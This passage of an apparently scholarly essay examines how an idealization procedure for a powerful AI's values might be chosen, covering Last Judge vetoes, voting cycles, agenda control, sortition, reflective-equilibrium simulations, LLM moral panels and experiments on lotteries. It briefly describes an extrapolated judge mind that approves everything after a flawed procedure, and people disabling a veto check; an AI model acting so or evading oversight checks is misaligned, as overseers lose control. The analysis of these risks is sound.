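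Mara could approve a procedure before it runs, knowing how it works but not what it will produce. Someone could instead inspect the result and accept or reject it before the AI acts. Or programmers could ask the idealized Mara whether the procedure that produced her was good.

People who approve a procedure in advance may not understand what they are approving. Cederborg, in *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, doubts that any human understands extrapolation well enough for their acceptance of a particular procedure to mean much. People consent to operations they don't understand, but they can ask how earlier patients fared. Nobody has yet lived with an AI that acts on their idealized values, so Mara has no record to consult.

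Inspection avoids this problem because the inspector sees the result. Yudkowsky considered appointing a Last Judge, chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve or reject it. He asked whether the past should have a veto over the future. An American of 1800 who saw the America of 2000 might have been glad slavery was gone, but Yudkowsky thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage and perhaps doubted abolition if it led there. He considers it certain that something about a good future will horrify us. He also did not want to trust a procedure that nobody had checked, and left open whether a judge would be necessary.

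Suppose a procedure has a 20% chance of failing because of a bug. The judge vetoes 90% of failures, but she also vetoes half of the successes because they look strange to her.

| | Judge approves | Judge vetoes |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure worked | 40% | 40% |
| Procedure failed | 2% | 18% |

The judge cuts the chance that an approved result is a failure from 20% to about 5%. But more than two thirds of her vetoes block a result that was fine. If a veto only means a year of further checks, that seems a good trade. But if programmers respond by changing the procedure until she is satisfied, the endpoint will come to resemble her present views, and idealization will have achieved little.

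Cederborg argues that people still need to choose a good target for an AI even when a Last Judge can veto its launch. The check might malfunction, or reckless people might remove it because they are sure their target is right. Careful people might also switch it off if it kept vetoing the launch while a rival was about to release something terrible, because they could reasonably conclude that it was broken. A working check can also do harm by catching bugs that would otherwise have stopped a project from reaching a dreadful target. Cederborg compares the judge to a seat belt, which makes a sensible driver safer but endangers one who thinks it protects against everything.

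He is mainly concerned with a judge who has also been idealized, so that she can understand what she is judging. Suppose programmers try to extrapolate Steve to serve as the judge, but a mistaken assumption about what a human mind is makes the procedure extrapolate something slightly different. The resulting mind knows it didn't start from a human, feels it has no right to interfere with human projects, and approves everything. Steve doesn't object, because he never noticed the mistake. So an idealized judge needs her own idealization procedure, which somebody has to choose.

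### When the idealized self approves

Nearly any procedure can pass the test of being approved by the idealized Mara it produces, just as a thorough brainwashing can leave its victim grateful. The test is therefore weak, even though it seems to let her settle the matter for herself.

The test can also reject better procedures. Cederborg imagines Dave, a possible result of extrapolation who approves of a procedure if and only if it produces Dave. Suppose programmers could extrapolate Steve in ten ways. Nine lead to thoughtful people who see flaws in how they came about, and the tenth leads to Dave. If the programmers keep only the results that approve of their own origins, Dave will represent Steve, even if the other nine all reject any test that favours people like Dave.

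Approval is more informative when it comes from a different endpoint. If the Mara who reflected alone and ended at X thinks that reflecting with one's family is also a sound method, she isn't just praising the method that led to her own views. But she would have to judge the family method apart from its result, because she disagrees with the result.

### Whoever orders the votes

Suppose three procedures are on the menu: solitary deliberation (A), deliberation with one's family (B) and debate among copies of oneself (C). The voters form three equal groups.

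- One group ranks A over B over C.
- Another ranks B over C over A.
- The last ranks C over A over B.

A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one, so these rankings form a cycle, as the rankings of Mara's selves could have done. An official who wants C can therefore put A against B first, and then the winner against C. Voters might anticipate this. The group that ranks A first does better to vote for B in the first round, because A would lose to C in the final vote and B would beat C, but the official can anticipate that strategy too.

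| First vote | Enters last | Winner if everyone votes honestly | Winner if everyone looks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | C | C | B |
| B against C | A | A | C |
| A against C | B | B | A |

Either way, the official can make any of the three win by choosing the order.

McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, extended this to menus with infinitely many options. For example, procedures might differ in how long people reflect and how much their emotions count, which makes each procedure a point in a two-dimensional space. In the model, each voter has a favourite point and prefers points closer to it. McKelvey showed that a series of majority votes can lead from any point to any other, unless some point beats or ties every other. Such a point almost never exists in two or more dimensions. McKelvey (1979), in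 *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended the result to much more general preferences and found that the votes can lead to outcomes that everybody likes less than some alternative.

Suppose an AI has 99 units of resources to spend on Mara's, Ivo's and Noor's endpoints, and each person votes for whichever proposal gives their own endpoint more.

| Proposal | Mara | Ivo | Noor | Who prefers it to the one before |
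|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33 | 33 | 33 | |
| 1 | 0 | 50 | 49 | Ivo and Noor |
| 2 | 10 | 60 | 0 | Mara and Ivo |
| 3 | 20 | 0 | 10 | Mara and Noor |
| 4 | 0 | 5 | 15 | Ivo and Noor |
| 5 | 1 | 6 | 0 | Mara and Ivo |

Every proposal passes by two to one, and after five votes all three are far worse off than at the start.

In practice, whoever controls the agenda has less power than this suggests. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, point out that the agenda setter must know everybody's preferences, that people must vote for proposals they barely prefer, and that long agendas may be necessary. They measure how scattered the voters are by the "yolk", the smallest circle that touches every line with no more than half the voters' favourite points on either side. If the yolk has a radius of 1, no single vote can move the outcome more than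 2 units further from its centre. Going from 10 units out to 30 therefore takes at least ten votes, with proposals that swing widely from side to side. If a rule also forbids any proposal more than 6 units from the current one, a vote that starts 30 units out can move the outcome only about 0.2 units further.

The yolk is usually smaller when there are more voters. A public vote among billions of people would therefore be hard to steer far from the centre, while a committee of three could end up almost anywhere. This seems a good reason to worry more about votes in the small groups that draft a menu than about votes on the menu.

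Parliamentary procedure also limits the setter, because the vote on the status quo usually comes last. The final proposal must then beat the status quo, so the best the setter can get is her favourite among the options that a majority prefers to the status quo. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* argues, however, that legislatures allow more types of agenda than most of these models do, and that this restores much of the setter's influence even when voters look ahead.

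### The power of a bad fallback

The public often gets a single proposal to accept or reject rather than a series of votes. Romer and Rosenthal (1978) modelled this with local budgets in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*. An official who wants to spend as much as possible proposes a budget, and if the voters reject it, the budget reverts to a level fixed by law (the reversion point). They assume that the official knows what voters want, everyone votes, and the vote is held only once.

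Suppose procedures differ only in how far they may depart from people's present values. At 0 the AI acts on people's present wishes, and at 100 it extrapolates without limit. The median voter wants 50, the company that writes the proposal wants 90, and everyone prefers options closer to their own favourite. The reversion point is the outcome if voters reject the proposal. If it is 20, the median voter will accept anything up to 80, which is equally far from 50, so the company proposes 80 and it passes. If it is 45, she will accept nothing above 55. Once the reversion point reaches 50, the company can't get anything above it approved.

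The worse the result of rejection, the more the proposer can get. In Romer and Rosenthal's example of three voters and an old bridge, if the bridge is bad enough, the voters approve a new one so expensive that all three would have preferred to spend less. Romer and Rosenthal warn that forcing agencies to justify their budgets from zero, a reform intended to cut spending, may increase it, because legislators who can't let an important programme drop to zero will accept a bloated one.

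Now suppose the company tells the public that rejecting its procedure will mean an AI with no guidance, which everyone considers worse than any point on the scale. The company can propose 90 and get every vote, even though half the voters want 50 or less. A unanimous vote would show only that people preferred 90 to an AI with no guidance.

In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the law fixes the reversion point, and the official can't change it. An AI company might control both the proposal and what happens if it fails, or at least what the public believes will happen. If the company warns that rejection would lead to the release of an unguided AI, but would in fact delay the release, it is bluffing, though voters may not dare to find out. If a reckless rival really would release an unguided AI first, the company can win approval for 90 without bluffing.

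A company could also benefit from holding several votes. *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1979) considers this possibility along with uncertain turnout. If approval is permanent and rejection is not, the company needs to win only once. If a proposal that most people dislike has a 20% chance of passing in each vote because few of its opponents may turn out, five votes give it about a 67% chance of passing.

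### Rules that choose themselves

Someone must also pick the voting rule for ratification. Voters could choose it themselves, but they would need a rule for that vote too. One way to stop the regress is to look for a rule that would win a vote held under the same rule.

The nine simulated selves who ranked X, Y and Z show how weak this test can be. Plurality elected X, a runoff elected Y and the Borda count elected Z. If each self ranks the three rules by the endpoints they produce, a plurality vote on the rules picks plurality, a runoff picks the runoff, and a Borda count picks the Borda count. Each rule therefore selects itself, just as each idealized self might approve of its own origins.

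*Self‐Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard‐Satterthwaite Theorems* (Koray, 2000) uses a much stricter test, which requires a rule to choose itself whatever the voters' rankings and whichever rivals it faces. Plurality fails if its only rival is the Borda count, because the choice is then between X and Z, and Z wins by five to four. The Borda count also fails. If three of five selves rank X over Y over Z and the other two rank Y over Z over X, the Borda count elects Y, by 7 points to 6 for X, while pairwise majority voting elects X. When the five use the Borda count to choose between those two rules, pairwise majority voting wins by three to two, because three of them prefer X to Y.

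Koray considered voting rules that treat all options alike and elect any option that everyone ranks first. He proved that the only such rules that always choose themselves when used to pick a voting rule are dictatorships, in which one voter's ranking decides the outcome.

*Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* (2025) reaches a more encouraging result for cases where one option would beat every other in a pairwise vote. There, majority rule, which elects that option, is the only rule that treats all voters and all options alike, respects unanimity, and selects itself when used to choose between itself and any single rival. This is a good argument for majority rule when people's views differ along one dimension, but it doesn't help with A, B and C, where no option beats both of the others.

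In *Choosing How to Choose*, Barberà and Jackson (2004) study groups that choose how many votes a change should need. They call a threshold self-stable if no rival threshold can win enough votes to replace it. Suppose 60 of 100 members want changes to need 20 votes, and the other 40 want them to need 50. A threshold of 20 doesn't last because the 40 have enough votes to replace it, and a threshold of 50 doesn't last because the 60 do. No other threshold is self-stable either.

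Many constitutions avoid this by making the rules harder to change than ordinary laws. If changing the threshold takes 61 votes, neither group can do so alone. But then any threshold from 20 to 50 will last once it is in place, so the people who write the first constitution decide which one applies. Stability is therefore little reason to think that the rule is the right one.

### Opening the menu

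If a company controls the menu, an obvious response is to let anyone nominate a procedure. When the company proposes 80, somebody can nominate 50, which most voters prefer. How well this works depends on the voting rule. Suppose voters' favourites are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and there are nominations at 10, 35, 50, 65 and 90. Under plurality, the procedures at 10 and 90 tie for the lead with 22.5% each, and the one at 50 comes last with 15%, although it would beat each of the others in a pairwise vote. With pairwise votes, 50 wins whatever the order. But if procedures differ in more than one way, there may be no procedure that beats all the others, and then the order of the votes matters again.

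Open nomination also produces long menus. If people nominate ten thousand procedures, someone has to shorten the list, and whoever shortens it gains much of the power the company lost. Romer and Rosenthal mention that coming up with new alternatives can be costly, as with citizens' initiatives in California. A company with a thousand engineers can nominate a fully specified procedure much more easily than a village can.

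### Requiring a larger majority

A supermajority requirement makes a self-serving proposal harder to pass. If voters' favourites are spread evenly from 0 to 100, a proposal wins the votes of everyone whose favourite is closer to it than to the reversion point. The company wants 90, and the table shows the highest proposal it would make and win.

| If voters reject the proposal | Simple majority | Two thirds | Three quarters |
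|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 67 | 50 |
| 20 | 80 | 47 | 30 |
| 45 | 55 | nothing passes | nothing passes |
| An unguided AI, worse than anything on the scale | 90 | 90 | 90 |

Requiring a larger majority moves the result towards the reversion point, which isn't always where most people want it. With a reversion point of 20 and a three-quarters rule, the result is 30, although the median voter wants 50. When everyone fears the reversion point, a supermajority requirement has no effect, even though this is when voters most need protection from the company.

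Supermajority requirements prevent short voting cycles. Nobody can consistently rank A over B, B over C and C over A, so each voter supports at most two of the three steps, and average support for a step can't exceed two thirds. A threshold above two thirds rules out any cycle among three options. Preventing longer cycles requires higher thresholds, since a cycle of ten options is possible with up to 90% support for every step. Higher thresholds also make the status quo harder to replace. If A is in place and the threshold is 70%, A stays even if two thirds of voters prefer C.

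### Drawing the drafters by lot

The setter has power partly because her views are unusual. If a lottery picks one voter at random to write the proposal, the drafter's favourite is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. With a reversion point of 20 and majority approval, a drafter who wants something between 20 and 80 gets it, one who wants more gets 80, and one who wants less gets 20. The average result is 50, which is what the median voter wants. But there is a one-in-five chance of 80 and a one-in-five chance of 20, so some of the arbitrariness now comes from the draw instead of the company.

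Drawing a panel reduces the variation. If a lottery picks 101 people and they settle on the median of their favourites, that median will fall between 45 and 55 about two thirds of the time. This holds even if the fallback is an unguided AI, because it depends on the drafters' own views rather than on voters being willing to reject the proposal. Of the remedies here, a panel seems the best when the fallback is frightening.

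The panel still has to learn what idealization procedures are, probably from experts, some of whom may work for the company. Those experts could present three procedures in detail and mention a fourth only in passing. If the panel has to choose along several dimensions, its majority preferences may also cycle, which would let the chair influence the outcome by setting the agenda. A panel of 101 people is easier to steer this way than a whole electorate, because its yolk is usually larger.

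### Looking for a neutral fallback

A reversion point close to what the median voter wants leaves a proposer almost no power. But whoever chose that point would already have to know what the median voter wants, and then there would be little need for a vote.

Delay favours some people over others, as an AI's cautious defaults do, although it looks like a more neutral fallback. In the model, patients dying of a disease that a powerful AI might cure would accept almost any procedure to avoid a ten-year wait. If there are enough of them, the company can take advantage of their need and win approval for 90.

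The fallback could also be another draft by somebody else. Suppose that if voters reject the company's proposal, a randomly drawn voter writes the next one, and the result goes to 20 only if voters reject that too. If people dislike each extra point of distance equally, the median voter expects a first rejection to leave her 21 points from her favourite on average. She will therefore accept nothing above 71 from the company, compared with 80 before, and adding more rounds lowers the limit further. This works only if people are able to wait and believe that the second draft will happen. They would find that easier to believe if a law fixed the sequence in advance and put someone other than the company in charge of it. Such a law would need drafters too, but they could write it before anyone knew which procedure the company would propose.

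## Simulations and AI systems that run several procedures

People voting on a menu of procedures would know more if someone had already run each one and compared the endpoints. Nobody can do this for full idealization, but philosophers and computer scientists have run much simpler procedures thousands of times and recorded how often the results agree.

### Reflective equilibrium on a computer

Many philosophers use reflective equilibrium to improve their moral views. They start with judgments, look for principles that explain them, revise whichever fits badly, and stop when the judgments and principles agree. Beisbart, Betz and Brun turned this method into a computer program in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (2021).

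In their examples, a topic consists of seven sentences. An agent can accept, reject or take no view on each, which allows 3⁷ = 2,187 positions. Fixed arguments link the sentences, so accepting one may commit the agent to others. A theory is a set of sentences that serve as principles. The program scores each combination of judgments and theory by a weighted sum:

*w*₁ × account + *w*₂ × systematicity + *w*₃ × faithfulness

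Account measures how well the theory's implications match the judgments. Systematicity rewards theories with few principles and many implications, and faithfulness penalizes dropping the judgments the agent started with. The weights on these three measures add up to 1. The program picks the best theory for the current judgments, then the best judgments for that theory, and repeats this until neither changes. It breaks ties at random.

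In one example, an agent starts with five judgments. Two principles each imply three of them and contradict one other, a different one in each case. Two final states tie for the highest score, and chance decides which one the program reaches. If the agent starts with the opposite view on one of the five, the tie disappears.

Beisbart and colleagues ran the program from 500 random sets of starting judgments, and 95% of the runs ended in a state with the highest possible score. In another 500 runs with random weights, 88% did. So the step-by-step process usually finds a state that scores highest under the formula used, but these figures don't show whether the same state would score highest under different formulas.

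Freivogel's *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (2023) used the program to study agreement between agents. He generated 13,000 random sets of arguments and gave each set two agents with different starting judgments, making 26,000 starting points. He counted only runs that ended in full equilibrium, where the score is the highest possible and the theory implies all the agent's judgments and nothing else. Of the 13,621 starting points that led to such a state, 77% led to only one, and the rest could lead to several, depending on how ties were broken. In 2,444 pairs, each agent had only one possible endpoint, and in 648 of those pairs (27%) the two agents had the same one.

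Agents can also agree partially. Freivogel calls two positions compatible if someone could hold both without contradiction. Only 7% of the pairs of starting positions were compatible, compared with 31% of the pairs of endpoints. Part of that rise comes from removing contradictions within each agent's starting judgments, since a self-contradictory position is compatible with nothing.

He also tried every possible non-empty starting position in 30 sets of arguments. Typically, about 870 of the 2,186 positions led to full equilibrium, with only 22 different endpoints. But in all 30 sets, every sentence appeared in some endpoint and its negation appeared in another, so an AI that acted only on conclusions shared by every endpoint would have had none to act on. This is a severe test, because it includes starting positions that no real person would hold.

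### What the weights decide

Freivogel repeated his analysis with four other weightings.

| Weights on account, systematicity, faithfulness | Pairs of agents with the same single endpoint | Pairs of endpoints that are compatible | Typical number of different endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 34% | 57% | 16 |
| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 15% | 23% | 55 |
| 0.55, 0.20, 0.25 | 24% | 30% | 33 |
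| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 27% | 31% | 22 |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 31% | 31% | 32 |

He concludes that the findings are fairly robust, and compatibility rises under all five weightings, but agents agree more than twice as often under the first as under the second. He chose the fourth for his main results after searching for weights that often produce full equilibria. That is sensible for a study, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who lost a cherished judgment because faithfulness counted for only a tenth of the score. Beisbart and colleagues consider treating particular weights as part of the method, letting them vary with the topic, or leaving them to the agent, though they admit that the last option may make the method look arbitrary.

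The results also depend on how the formula's penalties grow. In the original program, they grow with the square of the mismatch. Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, also tried penalties that grow in proportion to it. With these linear penalties, the best state always fits its theory perfectly if account has more weight than faithfulness, and always keeps every starting judgment if faithfulness has more weight. When the two weights are nearly equal, a tiny change in them can therefore determine whether the procedure gives up starting judgments for a perfect fit or keeps them all. Across 576,000 set-ups, Freivogel and Cacean found no version that did best in every respect.

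### Ten agents who start together

In these simulations, agents see the whole topic at once. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) instead simulates ten agents who consider cases one at a time without talking to each other. Each case is a list of yes-or-no features. A principle consists of a central case and a tolerance, which is how far other cases can differ from the central case and still fall under the principle.

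Suppose Mara is working out who deserves moral consideration based on whether a being feels pain, uses language, makes plans and is human. Her central case is a being that feels pain, talks and plans but isn't human, and she includes any being that differs from it in at most one feature. She then meets a man who talks and plans but cannot feel pain. She intuitively thinks he counts, but he differs from her central case in two features. She can include him by making her central case human or by dropping pain from it. The first change excludes a robot that talks and plans but feels nothing, and the second makes that robot her central case.

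Agents in the simulation can also change their tolerance, suppress the intuition or postpone the case. They never reconsider a case once they have classified it. Baumgaertner and Lassiter chose this rule to help ensure that every agent reaches an equilibrium, but it also makes the effects of early accidents permanent.

When the ten agents started with different principles, they usually ended with nearly ten different equilibria. Agents that started with the same principle drifted apart less, but they drifted further when they had intuitions about more cases or considered the cases in different orders. The agents converged well only when they shared a starting principle, a ranking of features, a way of handling conflicts, the number of intuitions and the order of cases, and even then they didn't always agree. So fixing the order of Mara's arguments might not fix her endpoint, because she could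 still respond to the same conflict in different ways. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that agents who shared information would converge more reliably, but they didn't simulate this.

Simulating more lifelike people adds further choices. In *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) simulated three rival psychological theories, including cognitive dissonance, on which people change their attitudes to relieve the discomfort of having acted against them. They had to adjust the simulations by hand until the expected effects appeared, and the results depended on details that the original theories had mostly left out. Programmers adjusting a simulation of idealized Mara would not have the experiments on real people that tell psychologists which effects to aim for, and might stop when the result looked right to them.

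### Parliaments in software

Other programs combine several moral theories or people's differing views. "Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty" (2021) trained software agents to act on several moral theories at once, and the Habermas Machine (2024) used language models to draft statements that a divided group could endorse. In the Moral Parliament Tool, made by the research organization Rethink Priorities, users can change the voting rule and see how the allocation changes.

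Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler propose "Automated Parliaments" of AI delegates. In their moral version, the delegates represent deontology (which judges acts by duties and rules), utilitarianism and virtue ethics. Each delegate writes an answer to a question, and the others edit it in turn. All the delegates then score the edited answers from 0 to 1, and the system picks the answer with the highest average score, weighted by credence in each theory.

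They tested only the scoring. Human raters, whom they don't name, had scored how well each of 60 answers to moral questions fitted each of the three theories. The researchers showed 40 of these to the chatbots Claude, Bard and ChatGPT as examples, then asked for three scores on each of the other 20. The loss is the sum of the squared differences between a chatbot's scores and the human ones. For the baseline, each chatbot saw no examples and gave a single score, which was used for all three theories. The reported 57.3% reduction in loss is the average for the three chatbots.

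| | Claude | Bard | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline loss | 4.60 | 12.23 | 10.6 |
| Parliament loss | 2.98 | 3.39 | 3.78 |
| Reduction | 35.2% | 72.3% | 64.3% |
| Loss from scoring everything 0.8 | 3.66 | 3.66 | 3.66 |

The last row, calculated from the human scores, shows how weak the baseline was. A judge who gave every answer 0.8 without reading it would have reduced the baseline loss by 52% on average, more than ChatGPT's parliament did. This works because most of the 20 answers are respectable, and all three theories rate them fairly highly. The baseline also had a built-in disadvantage, since even the best possible single score for each answer leaves a loss of 2.77.

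The human scores are rough. In two of the examples, the question is whether one may break a promise for something more important, in almost identical words, and the answer is that promises should always be kept. The raters gave this answer 0.8 for virtue ethics in one case and 0.6 in the other. A low loss therefore shows that a chatbot can imitate a few people's opinions about what each theory implies, but not that those opinions are right or that a parliament of these three theories should decide anything.

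The scores are more useful for seeing how the outcome depends on the rule. One example approves of sacrificing one life to save many, and the raters scored it 0.1 for deontology, 1 for utilitarianism and 0.8 for virtue ethics. Another rejects sacrificing one life to save five, and they scored it 1, 0 and 0.6. Suppose these are rival answers to the same question.

| Rule | Each theory has a third of the weight | Deontology has 45%, the others 27.5% each |
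|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | Sacrifice, 0.63 to 0.53 | Don't, 0.62 to 0.54 |
| Majority vote | Sacrifice, 67% to 33% | Sacrifice, 55% to 45% |
| Draw one theory | 33% chance of "don't" | 45% chance of "don't" |
| Unanimity | No verdict | No verdict |

A majority vote gives the same answer under both weightings, but a deontologist will ask why anyone chose voting over averaging, and running the software cannot justify that choice.

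### Panels of language models

An ensemble can also consist of different AI models. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) put two dilemmas to eight of them. In the first, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Seven models would pull the lever and one declined to choose. In the second, the only way to stop the trolley is to push someone off a footbridge into its path. Six models would not push, one declined to choose, and Gemini would push.

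A majority vote of this panel would pull the lever but not push the person off the bridge. Drawing one model at random would give a one-in-eight chance of pushing the person. Under a unanimity rule, the panel reaches no verdict on the bridge case, and whether it reaches one on the lever case depends on whether declining counts as dissent.

Borderline answers matter in other panels too. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) combines the moral ratings of four or five models. Counting borderline ratings as "acceptable" noticeably changed the measured alignment of two models, Llama-13B and GPT-3.5, on deontology and utilitarianism. The paper compares plain averaging with expectation maximization, which alternates between estimating a panel's consensus and estimating how closely each member follows it.

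Giving more weight to models that are close to the consensus can leave a dissenting model with almost no influence. Suppose three models rate an act 0.8 and a fourth rates it 0.2, so the average is 0.65. If each model's weight is then proportional to 1 divided by its squared distance from that average, the fourth model's weight falls from 25% to about 4%, and the consensus rises to 0.78. This is reasonable if the fourth model is unreliable. But if the other three are near-copies of one another, their agreement is weak evidence that they are reliable, and the rule still gives them more weight because of it.

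Letting models talk before they give verdicts can also change the result. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) compares models that rate a moral decision alone with models that first discuss it in a group. Both give their final ratings privately, from 1 to 7. It finds that groups are more utilitarian, which suggests that averaging solitary verdicts would not reproduce a group's conclusion. If simulated people behave the same way, Mara's solitary deliberation and Ivo's deliberation with his family could lead to different endpoints even if they began with the same values.

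### Whether similar models are separate procedures

Most large language models learn from overlapping collections of text, so a panel of eight may contain far fewer than eight independent opinions. If there is a right answer and every pair of models has errors with correlation *r*, averaging *n* equally accurate models is about as reliable as averaging *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, eight models are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to just under 2.

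To use the formula, researchers have to measure errors, which they can't do if there are no independent facts about values. The trolley answers treat the lever and the footbridge differently, as people do. This pattern may come from good reasons or from millions of pages written by people who share the same intuition.

Whether two similar models should count separately also depends on what the ensemble is for. If Mara wants to know which of her judgments stay the same when the method changes, eight models with much the same training are a weak test. But if different people have each nominated the adviser they trust, that two advisers are similar is no reason to take away one person's say.

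Assigning roles to a single model produces more variety, at least on the surface. Ouwerx and colleagues list sample answers that Claude wrote for each of their three theories. On whether it is okay to lie to children about Santa Claus, the deontological answer is no, the utilitarian answer is yes if it makes people happier, and the virtue-ethical answer is that honesty and wonder can coexist. But all three come from Claude's idea of what the theories imply. For example, Claude's deontological answer on whether to cap chief executives' pay is no, because market contracts must be upheld, but many deontologists would disagree.

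One practical check is to add copies on purpose and see whether the outcome changes. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) provides material for testing voting rules this way. For each of three moral questions, it specifies ten answers by how strongly each should reflect six moral concerns, such as care and equality. It deliberately repeats some specifications, so the three sets contain only seven, eight and seven distinct ones. If removing the repeats changes the winner, the voting rule is rewarding or punishing duplication. The check is easy because the researchers know which answers are near-copies. With models from different companies, they would first have to score similarity, as with procedures in an ensemble.

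## Laboratory experiments on lots, veils and menus

Software can show how a result changes with the voting rule, but not whether Mara would accept losing a lottery, or whether Ivo would stand by a principle after learning what he lost by it. Researchers have tested reactions like these in experiments where people had to choose between patients, incomes or aircraft.

### Equal reasons and an unpopular coin

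Keren and Teigen (2010), in *Decisions by coin toss*, told 119 students at a Dutch university about a car crash. A 69-year-old woman and a 32-year-old man both need intensive care to survive, and the hospital has one free unit. The man caused the crash, but he can expect to live longer. About half of the students judged which patient there was stronger reason to treat, and 59% thought the reasons equally strong. The other students decided what the doctors should do. Only 17% of them chose a coin toss, although a doctor in the story recommended it.

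Keren and Teigen put similar questions to other groups of students.

| What the students considered | Reasons equally strong | Would toss a coin |
|---|---|---|
| Two crash victims | 59% | 17% |
| The same victims, asking what is most fair | 76% | 36% |
| Two patients who need one kidney | 53% | 26% |
| Whose name goes first on an article | 42% | 30% |
| Going to a play or a jazz concert | 42% | 52% |

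In the last two rows, the gap between the columns is small enough to be due to chance. People seem to accept a coin flip when little depends on the result and resist it when a life does, even if they can't say which life has the better claim. That is discouraging for anyone who wants to choose a powerful AI's idealization procedure by lot, since a great deal would depend on the result.

Making the loss less certain did not make the coin toss more popular. When the hospital had a second, older unit that gave the loser a 40% chance of surviving, 29% chose the coin, against 31% when the loser would die. Students were more willing to use the coin if the story stressed that neither doctor would budge (48%, against 23% for the plain story), or if the third doctor asked whether anyone had a better idea (40%).

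Wording had a larger effect. In another version of the experiment, 30% would toss a coin, 67% would "use a random device" and 78% would give both victims an equal chance, although a coin is a random device that gives both an equal chance. When the students read that the doctors had already decided to choose at random, they ranked a coin as the fairest method more often than drawing a name, picking a room number or asking a nurse, so they had no objection to coins as such. A survey may therefore find a large majority in favour of giving every reasonable idealization procedure an equal chance, even though most people would reject the actual draw when they saw it.

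Opinions also depended on what people had just read. On a scale from 0 to 10, students who first read about the old woman and the young man rated the coin's acceptability at 3.3 on average, and those who first read about two middle-aged women rated it at 3.0. Each group then read the other story, and the average ratings were 5.5 for the two women and 1.7 for the old woman and the young man. The comparison presumably made students notice that nothing distinguished the two women, whereas there were reasons for and against the old woman and the young man. Choosing between idealization procedures is more like choosing between the old woman and the young man, since people can usually think of reasons for each procedure.

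One experiment gives more support to lots. Students rated the acceptability of tossing a coin for the kidney at 3.7 when the doctor knew neither patient, and at 5.5 when one patient was the doctor's distant relative. This fits Stone's argument that lots keep improper reasons out of a decision. A company choosing a procedure for everyone would have its own interests, so it resembles the doctor whose relative needs the kidney. Even in the relative's case, students found the coin toss only about as acceptable as giving the kidney to one of the patients.

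Keren and Teigen also mention an unpublished experiment about a single cancer patient whose doctor cannot decide between two treatments and tosses a coin. People disliked this too, although no other patient was competing for treatment. If that result holds up, Mara might object to a draw among her own six orders even when nobody else's values are at stake.

Nearly all these participants were Dutch students reading short stories about emergencies in which nobody could wait. Keren and Teigen cite a survey with a more representative sample and a less urgent decision. Oberholzer-Gee, Bohnet and Frey asked Swiss residents in the 1990s how to choose sites for nuclear waste, and only 26% found a lottery acceptable. More people accepted negotiation or a decision by foreign experts.

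### Draws with money at stake

People who play for money seem more tolerant of decisions made by lot. Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels (2006), in *Fair procedures. Evidence from games involving lotteries*, used a game in which two players both gain by agreeing but prefer different agreements. One player proposes an agreement and the other accepts or rejects it. When the researchers added a fair proposal to the options, it made little difference whether this was an even-handed division or an unbiased lottery. In another game, where a random draw picked the offer, players accepted a lopsided result more readily if the draw was unbiased.

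That second result supports Spiekermann's idea that a loser can accept a draw if she could easily have won. It also suggests that list-stuffing would make people much less willing to accept a lottery. If Ivo learned that Mara's allies had entered three versions of solitary deliberation against his one procedure, he would have the same complaint as a player who lost a biased draw.

But people may accept a result in return for a nearly worthless chance at a better one. Grimalda, Kar and Proto (2008) studied the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to split some money and both players get nothing if the other player refuses. Subjects played 20 anonymous rounds with changing partners. When the weaker player had a 1% chance of becoming the proposer, proposers offered significantly less and the weaker players accepted more often than when they had no chance.

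Wasserman and Henning argued that a chance that fails gives the loser nothing, but these players behaved as if even a tiny chance counted for something. I don't think this refutes the philosophers, since a player can be wrong about what she has received. It does suggest a way to get people to comply while giving up little. A company could reserve a 1% chance for a procedure drawn from the public's nominations, keep 99% for its own, and meet less resistance than if it offered no chance at all.

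Two other findings suggest that people want a result to look based on reasons. In *Rituals of reason* (Bouacida and Foucart, 2025), participants chose how to allocate a reward that half of them would get, using either an open lottery or another procedure that was just as unpredictable and had the same success rate. They tended to avoid the lottery, particularly when the alternative resembled a test of merit. The second of the study's two experiments, run in August 2023, used a representative sample of 600 US residents, so the aversion does not seem confined to Dutch students.

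An earlier version of *Rituals of Reason* reports that subjects did not, on the whole, expect any procedure to improve their odds, but that they disliked obviously arbitrary alternatives. The public might therefore prefer an idealization procedure chosen by an elaborate expert assessment to one chosen by a fair lottery, even if the assessment had no bearing on which procedure was better. A remedy that hides its arbitrary choices could then be more popular than one that shows them, so popularity is poor evidence that a remedy has reduced arbitrariness.

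People's willingness to use a lottery may also depend on whom it affects. Estache, Foucart and Georgalos (2024) summarize the literature as showing that people are happy to let chance decide what happens to others but much less willing to be subject to a lottery themselves. They cite Schmidt and Trautmann (2023), who found that people dividing unequal outcomes between others will use a private lottery if they can. Keren and Teigen's students would not toss a coin for strangers, but they were deciding who would live, and anyone who tossed the coin would have had to answer for the result. An AI company that drew lots privately would avoid having to answer for the result, but it would lose the main advantage of a draw, which is that other people can inspect it.

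### Principles chosen behind a veil

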